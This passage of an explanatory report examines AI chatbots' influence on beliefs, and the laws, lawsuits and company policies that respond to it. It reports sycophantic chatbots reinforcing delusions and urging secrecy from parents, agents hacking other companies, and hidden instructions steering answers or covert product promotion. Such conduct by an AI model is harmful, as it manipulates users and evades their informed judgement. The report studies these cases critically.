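Network television shows that convergence can be harmful. Matthews and Vox both note that the networks relied heavily on official sources, such as politicians and diplomats. This gave Americans a shared picture of events, but it also helped their government fight the Vietnam War on the basis of lies, according to Vox. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could express the same views on television without trouble because attitudes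 in the country and at the news organisations had changed.

Experts can also share mistakes. According to Hvylya, Williams acknowledges that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the variety of ideas in society. Vox adds that convergence could make experts' honest mistakes harder to notice and correct.

Suppose someone checks a fact with three chatbots, each of which is wrong about one fact in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and a mistake will nearly always show up as a disagreement. If all three learned the same errors from the same text, they will all be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement will make the mistake look more credible. The similar training data that Matthews counts in favour of convergence therefore makes a second opinion less useful.

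Chatbots seem to offer a narrower range of information than a search engine. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports on a comparison of 27 systems. Their answers had become more varied over three years, but even the most varied system was nearly 19% less varied than a web search. This is a loss if the missing claims include a minority view that later turns out to be right, but not if they are false or repetitive.

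A medium with few suppliers is also easier to control. Roper objects that chatbots replace the owners of newspapers with the owners of AI companies, who have even less interest in challenging the powerful. Vox raises the possibility that an authoritarian government could make every major chatbot support its account of events. It also suggests that commercial incentives offer a safeguard, because training political bias into a model may make it worse at the work customers pay for. That safeguard looks weaker than it did in 2025, when xAI struggled to change Grok's politics without side effects. Grok 4.3 has a conservative slant, though it still gave the scientific view of climate change to users who had revealed nothing about themselves.

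Chatbots may also weaken the institutions they learn from. Vox points out that they take revenue from news organisations, which can then afford less of the reporting that chatbots summarise. On X, people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's arrival than expected from earlier trends, according to research that Indicator describes. If Grok caused the decline, a system that a single company controls partly replaced one that depends on agreement among many users.

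### Chatbots with more than one voice

One proposed remedy is for a chatbot to show users answers from several *personas* side by side, each with its own perspective or expertise. A resident who asked about the tram might see separate answers from a commuter, a shopkeeper on the route and a transport economist, and would have to weigh them. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, where they review research on chatbots that speak in a single authoritative voice. They argue that such chatbots discourage people from thinking for themselves, narrow their political views and flatten cultural differences.

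Personas would be easy to add because a single model can play all of them, but this also limits how much they can help. If the model learned a wrong cost for the tram, the shopkeeper and the economist will probably both repeat it. Independent sources can vary what an answer emphasises, as personas do, and can also catch factual errors.

Using several voices could also mislead people about settled questions. A supporter and an opponent can both contribute to a debate about whether the town should build the tram, but giving each side a persona on whether vaccines cause autism would falsely suggest that researchers are divided. A company would still have to decide which questions deserve more than one answer, so it would still influence what people come to see as open to debate.

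There is little evidence yet about how people would respond. Ghosh and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they note that most researchers test pluralistic AI with automated measures or expert ratings rather than with the people who would use it. Some users would probably compare the answers carefully, as intended. Others might read only the answers from the persona they already agreed with, and for them the chatbot would be more like cable television than like the three networks.

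## What does the evidence imply for law and company policy?

If companies decide which questions get one answer and which get several, governments may want some say in the decision. Whom a rule should target depends on what causes the effect. On the amplification view, the obvious targets are users who misuse a tool, such as a campaigner who asks for misleading messages about the tram, and operators who tell a chatbot to push their interests. If models tend to push beliefs in a particular direction, rules for users and operators won't help the resident who asks a neutral question, because the effect comes from a default that the developer set.

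### Rules for users

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who uses an AI system professionally, including paid campaigners. Since August 2026 such users have had to disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's transparency rules on 2 August. Since 2 December, developers of older systems have also had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form software can read. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

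In Europe, these rules would have applied to a video like the fake one of James Talarico, but they would do little about the tram campaigner's fifty messages. The Act also requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaigner who reads the messages and picks the best ones could easily qualify. The text that changed minds in the experiments was full of factual claims, so the exemption covers the more persuasive material.

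Companies also have rules for users. OpenAI prohibits using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its reports on propaganda operations show that it acts against some of the people it catches. But anyone can run an open model without agreeing to OpenAI's terms.

Models mostly argue for whichever side they are given, which is one reason to aim rules at users. The case for acting urgently is weaker, because nobody has shown that AI messages changed many votes in 2026.

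### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright, both for companies that supply AI systems and for those that deploy them. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Breaking one of the Act's prohibitions can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* uses the Commission's guidelines to set out the conditions a practice must meet before it is illegal. Someone must have put the system on the market or into use. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. That behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal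 link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Despite the word "purposefully", a company can violate the ban without meaning to manipulate anyone, unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The ban could therefore, in principle, cover an AI system's tendency to push beliefs in a direction that nobody chose.

The harm requirement excludes most of the effects researchers have measured. A resident who becomes slightly more favourable to a tram has not suffered significant harm. Neither has someone who chose a sponsored ebook, since most people who wanted the book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of automated profiling for political targeting, which could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

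The Act fits some of the commercial experiments better, because it separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is using an algorithm to target people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. This resembles the experiment in which models followed instructions to promote payday lenders to users in financial distress, though a court would still have to find significant harm.

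Under the guidelines, a system that appeals to emotion but is transparent and gives accurate information generally falls outside the ban. This protects ordinary advertising and political argument, but it also leaves room for paltering, which means misleading people with accurate statements. A chatbot that misleads people through its own errors doesn't break the ban if the company has told users that such errors can happen.

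### Companion chatbots

American states have written more specific rules for companion apps. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human.

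There is little evidence that reminding users they are talking to an AI protects them from influence, since advice about quarrels affected people just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Three hours is also a long wait for a reminder, given that the "one more thing" reply to a goodbye kept people from leaving after only five minutes of chat.

An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other engagement tactics, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. A rule against pressing users to stay after they say goodbye would be narrower and easy to test, since auditors could say goodbye a few hundred times and count the replies that urge them to stay. Flourish shows that a companion app can comply. The suicide procedures address a much graver harm, which those experiments did not study.

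### Suing a developer for its product's behaviour

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits test whether a developer is liable for what a chatbot does when no operator or malicious user has told it to do it.

Eight U.S. states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which won users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). They also allege that the design encouraged people to spend more time with the chatbot (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents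 what they had told it. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for young users.

The states rely on two legal theories. The first is consumer protection law, under which they accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. A state might win on this theory by showing that the company's statements contradicted what it knew, and the court would not have to decide how much ChatGPT's agreeableness affects people. The second is public nuisance, which concerns harm to public health or safety. Courts have disagreed about whether it applies to products, and Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in an opioid case in 2021.

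There is good evidence that the behaviour existed, including OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The evidence about motive is weaker. The known contributor to the behaviour in that update was a reward for thumbs-up ratings, not for longer conversations, so the states may need internal documents to show that OpenAI was trying to increase the time users spent with the model.

Proving that ChatGPT caused a particular injury will also be difficult. In most of the Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot had built on distorted ideas the patient already had, so OpenAI could argue that its product only amplified users' existing ideas. That defence is less convincing if the company trained the product to agree, because a product that tends to agree with everyone will predictably agree with people who are ill.

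Some of the allegations may be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that they may all concern incidents from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended. The timing of the incidents matters more for orders to change the product than for penalties over past conduct.

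OpenAI may also argue that the answers are protected speech. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage, and the parties later settled. The new suits could also end in settlements. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children, and promised new safety measures. A similar deal with OpenAI could change ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people without a court ruling on liability.

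A victory for the states might not be about persuasion either, because the suits also cover OpenAI's agents that hacked other companies. California's November suit likewise accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and, more broadly, charges that its models could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### Can a government require neutrality?

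President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, addresses political slant directly by allowing federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

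The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies mainly on documents from vendors, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model. Vendors also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. If an agency cancels a contract over a violation, the order lets it charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

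The neutrality principle applies only to intentional bias, though the bias need not cause harm. The European ban requires harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A slight leftward lean could fall outside both rules if it came from training data and raters without anyone choosing it. Most audits seem to have found a lean like this.

Supporters of the order can point out that the government is acting as a customer. An agency that uses a model to summarise public comments has good reason to refuse one that favours a side, and the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to everyone else. The problem is also real, since both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in most of the models they rated. A vendor can satisfy part of the order through disclosure, for example by showing the government its system prompt. On that reading, the order would prohibit hidden political instructions,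 like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa, without dictating what models must say about the country.

Critics reply that the order defines bias from one side. Its neutrality principle gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and its introduction mentions critical race theory and "transgenderism" but no conservative idea. The guidance doesn't set a test score for neutrality, so officials have considerable room to decide what counts as a violation. A company afraid of losing contracts might move its answers toward the administration's views without being told to. Because companies sell versions of the same model to the public, the change could reach people who never deal with the government.

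This pressure would become visible if the two principles conflicted. Under the truth-seeking principle, an AI system's answers on climate change should follow the scientific evidence rather than the midpoint between the parties' positions, but an official who considers the scientific consensus ideological could reach a different conclusion.

Official discretion can impose a bias, as the critics say, which is a reason not to let officials judge individual answers. DeepSeek's answers about China plausibly show what stronger state pressure can do. Requiring vendors instead to publish their instructions and their results on several tests of slant would expose a bias without the government having to define neutrality. Researchers could also compare a company's models before and after it won a federal contract to check whether the order was pushing answers in the administration's direction.

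### Company thresholds for dangerous persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's process for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model that still rated "high" after safeguards could not be released. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

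OpenAI now reserves the framework for severe risks that are measurable, new, and immediate or irreversible in their harm. Later research partly supports this decision. Researchers can measure persuasion well, and AI systems now beat expert humans at it, which seems new enough. But most of the effect fades within months. That doesn't rule out irreversible harm, because an election held the day after a persuasive campaign couldn't be undone.

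Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, leading to severe harm on a large scale. Current models already change beliefs substantially in conversation experiments, so whether a model crosses the threshold depends mostly on how the company judges the stakes and the scale of harm, which experiments on policy opinions don't measure. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2024 scaling policy because it thought the capability wasn't yet well enough understood.

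These thresholds suit the amplification view because they concern what a person could do with a persuasive model. A chatbot could fall well below all of them and still lean toward one party by default. OpenAI's Model Spec covers defaults, but the company can change it at any time.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks for their most advanced models. One of these is harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI signed, so it has promised European regulators that it will assess a risk it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier. Anthropic and Google also signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this requirement, and Meta refused to sign.

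Before releasing a model, a signatory to the code must identify how the model could cause each risk, analyse the danger and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), by EPD, a group that supports democracy, quotes the code's definition of harmful manipulation, which concerns "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. "Strategic" implies that somebody has a plan, so the definition fits an unplanned lean poorly, even though such a lean could affect far more people than most plans do. EPD wanted the code to name specific threats to elections, such as discouraging people from voting.

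The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the Act's duties are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

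Enforcement will depend on people who know how to test for manipulation. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the chapter's drafting said they wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 shortly before enforcement began. The testing method isn't settled. At a meeting described in CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the code's signatories were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios.

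### Warning people before they talk

A warning is much cheaper than an inspection and works even if the developer doesn't cooperate, as long as someone can get it to users. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

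In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They then answered four questions about housing policy and chose which of two campaign groups should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the warning or not. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take.

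| Warning | Reduction in persuasion, in points out of 100 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| General, housing | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| General, 15 political questions | 3.2 | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| General plus the AI's side, 15 political questions | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Across Orchinik and Rand's combined experiments, warnings reduced the shift in people's views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, which is useful because a company or school giving a general warning won't know what a hidden instruction says. The warnings didn't significantly lower people's overall trust in AI.

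The estimate that a warning halves how far people move may be optimistic. The combined reduction was 2.06 points, and people without a warning moved 8.42 points on average, which would be a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics and experiments differently, so they don't contradict each other, but the difference makes the size of the benefit less certain. People read the warning just before the conversation and answered questions just afterward. A notice they see every day might soon stop working, and some participants may have reported smaller changes because they thought they were supposed to resist.

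A warning can also make people resist good arguments. The experiments didn't test whether participants became better at rejecting misleading claims or just more stubborn, and Orchinik and Rand say future research should aim for the former. They caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't make it noticeably less persuasive.

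Warnings also did not protect people who used the slanted writing assistants. One possible reason is that participants in the new study were talking with an AI that openly argued against them, so they could recognise what the warning described. Someone finishing a sentence with autocomplete may not notice any attempt to persuade them. If so, warnings are best suited to persuasion that people can already see.

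### Accuracy, disclosure and audits

A truth constraint separates good arguments from bad ones better than a warning does, since the constraint weakened GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories far more than its arguments against them. An operator can add one in a single line, so a public body could sensibly require it when buying a chatbot. A general law would be harder to defend because someone would have to decide which disputed claims are accurate, and the constraint didn't stop paltering (misleading people with true statements).

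Publishing system prompts makes deliberate steering easier to catch. If xAI had published Grok's prompts before May 2025, people could have compared them with its odd answers about South Africa. But a company can publish one prompt and run another, and a lean that comes from training, as Grok 4.3's conservative one may, won't appear in any prompt. Most operators also keep their prompts private, partly for commercial reasons. A regulator could inspect these prompts confidentially. In the ebook experiment, such an inspection would have revealed the instruction to hide the persuasion.

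Warnings and "Sponsored" labels gave shoppers in that experiment little protection. A rule about the advice itself would probably protect them more. It could require a booking service to show a neutral comparison table, which worked well in the flight experiment, before recommending anything from a sponsor. European consumer law already requires search services to disclose paid results, so a duty to show the alternatives would be a moderate extension.

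Independent audits are the most useful addition for political slant, as long as nobody reduces them to one score. Because the result can depend on the scoring method, an audit should publish the system's answers and the results under several definitions of neutrality. It should also test the product people use, not just the developer interface, and repeat the test after each update. Companies would need to keep old versions available for comparison.

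Badouard (2026) writes in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* that authorities in France and elsewhere in Europe are recruiting data specialists and developing ways to audit chatbots. The first round of France's presidential election is due on 18 April 2027. A government that controlled an official audit could use it to apply political pressure. Letting universities and news organisations run the same tests would make that harder.

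### Is overt persuasion the better target?

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. That suggests regulators should worry less about hidden influence and concentrate on openly persuasive chatbots. Open persuasion is also easier to detect, because a campaign has to send it to many people, some of whom will complain.

But the total effect also depends on how many people are reached, so a small effect on many people can exceed a large effect on a few. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1,700 reply. If a conversation raises support for a policy by 21 percentage points, as the overt one did for a universal basic income, the campaign gains 357 supporters. If a company instead slips arguments into the ordinary chats of 100,000 users and raises support by 1 point, it gains 1,000. The second figure is very uncertain, because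 the experiment's margin of error, applied to 100,000 users, runs from a loss of 1,600 supporters to a gain of 3,700.

Users are also less likely to notice hidden influence when they have already raised the subject themselves. This was the case in the conversations about social media and in the ebook shop, where few people could tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

There is a case against targeting overt persuasion even if it has the larger effect. Open persuasion is a normal part of politics, and limiting effective arguments would restrict charities and small campaigns as well as propagandists. People who know they are being persuaded can also argue back, leave or read a warning, so they have more defences than people who don't know.

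Laws would therefore do better to target concealment and deception in any kind of conversation. A campaign could make its chatbot as persuasive as it liked if it said who was behind the chatbot and didn't invent facts. An operator would have to disclose any instruction for its chatbot to promote a policy or product during unrelated use. Only companies that run widely used chatbots can carry out stealth persuasion on a large scale, so regulators would have relatively few systems to inspect. Finding an unintended lean would still take audits, because it involves no secret instruction.

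### Strengthening institutions instead of controlling models

All these rules depend on somebody being able to control the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that such control will be enough. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making models behave as intended) is only one. They consider society's resilience the most neglected part. They also argue that established institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

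Their argument is about AI risks in general, and the persuasion research gives it some support, because a propagandist can switch models when one refuses. Making sure that voters have other sources to check may be more practical. For instance, if election offices publish clear pages that search tools can find, chatbots can draw on those pages instead of partisan sites that look like local news.

Many experts agree with this priority. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure*, a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that the vast majority of respondents wanted a coordinated effort to build resilience, and that they urged an "institutions-first" approach. Their agreement doesn't show that the approach would work, and "resilience" is broad enough to cover very different policies.

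Institutions also can't do much about conversations they never see. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and no school or newspaper could have protected the model's users that quickly. Kapoor and colleagues themselves think organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities do, which makes it risky to rely on institutional reform alone.

Controlling models requires strong institutions, so the choice between the two is less stark than it sounds. The Commission can now demand access to a model, but it needs enough skilled staff to test how the model affects people's beliefs. Courts need independent evidence about chatbots' behaviour, and researchers need access to versions that companies have withdrawn. A government that wants developers to correct their models' defaults will have to pay for some of this work, since companies have little reason to look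 for leanings that their customers haven't noticed.
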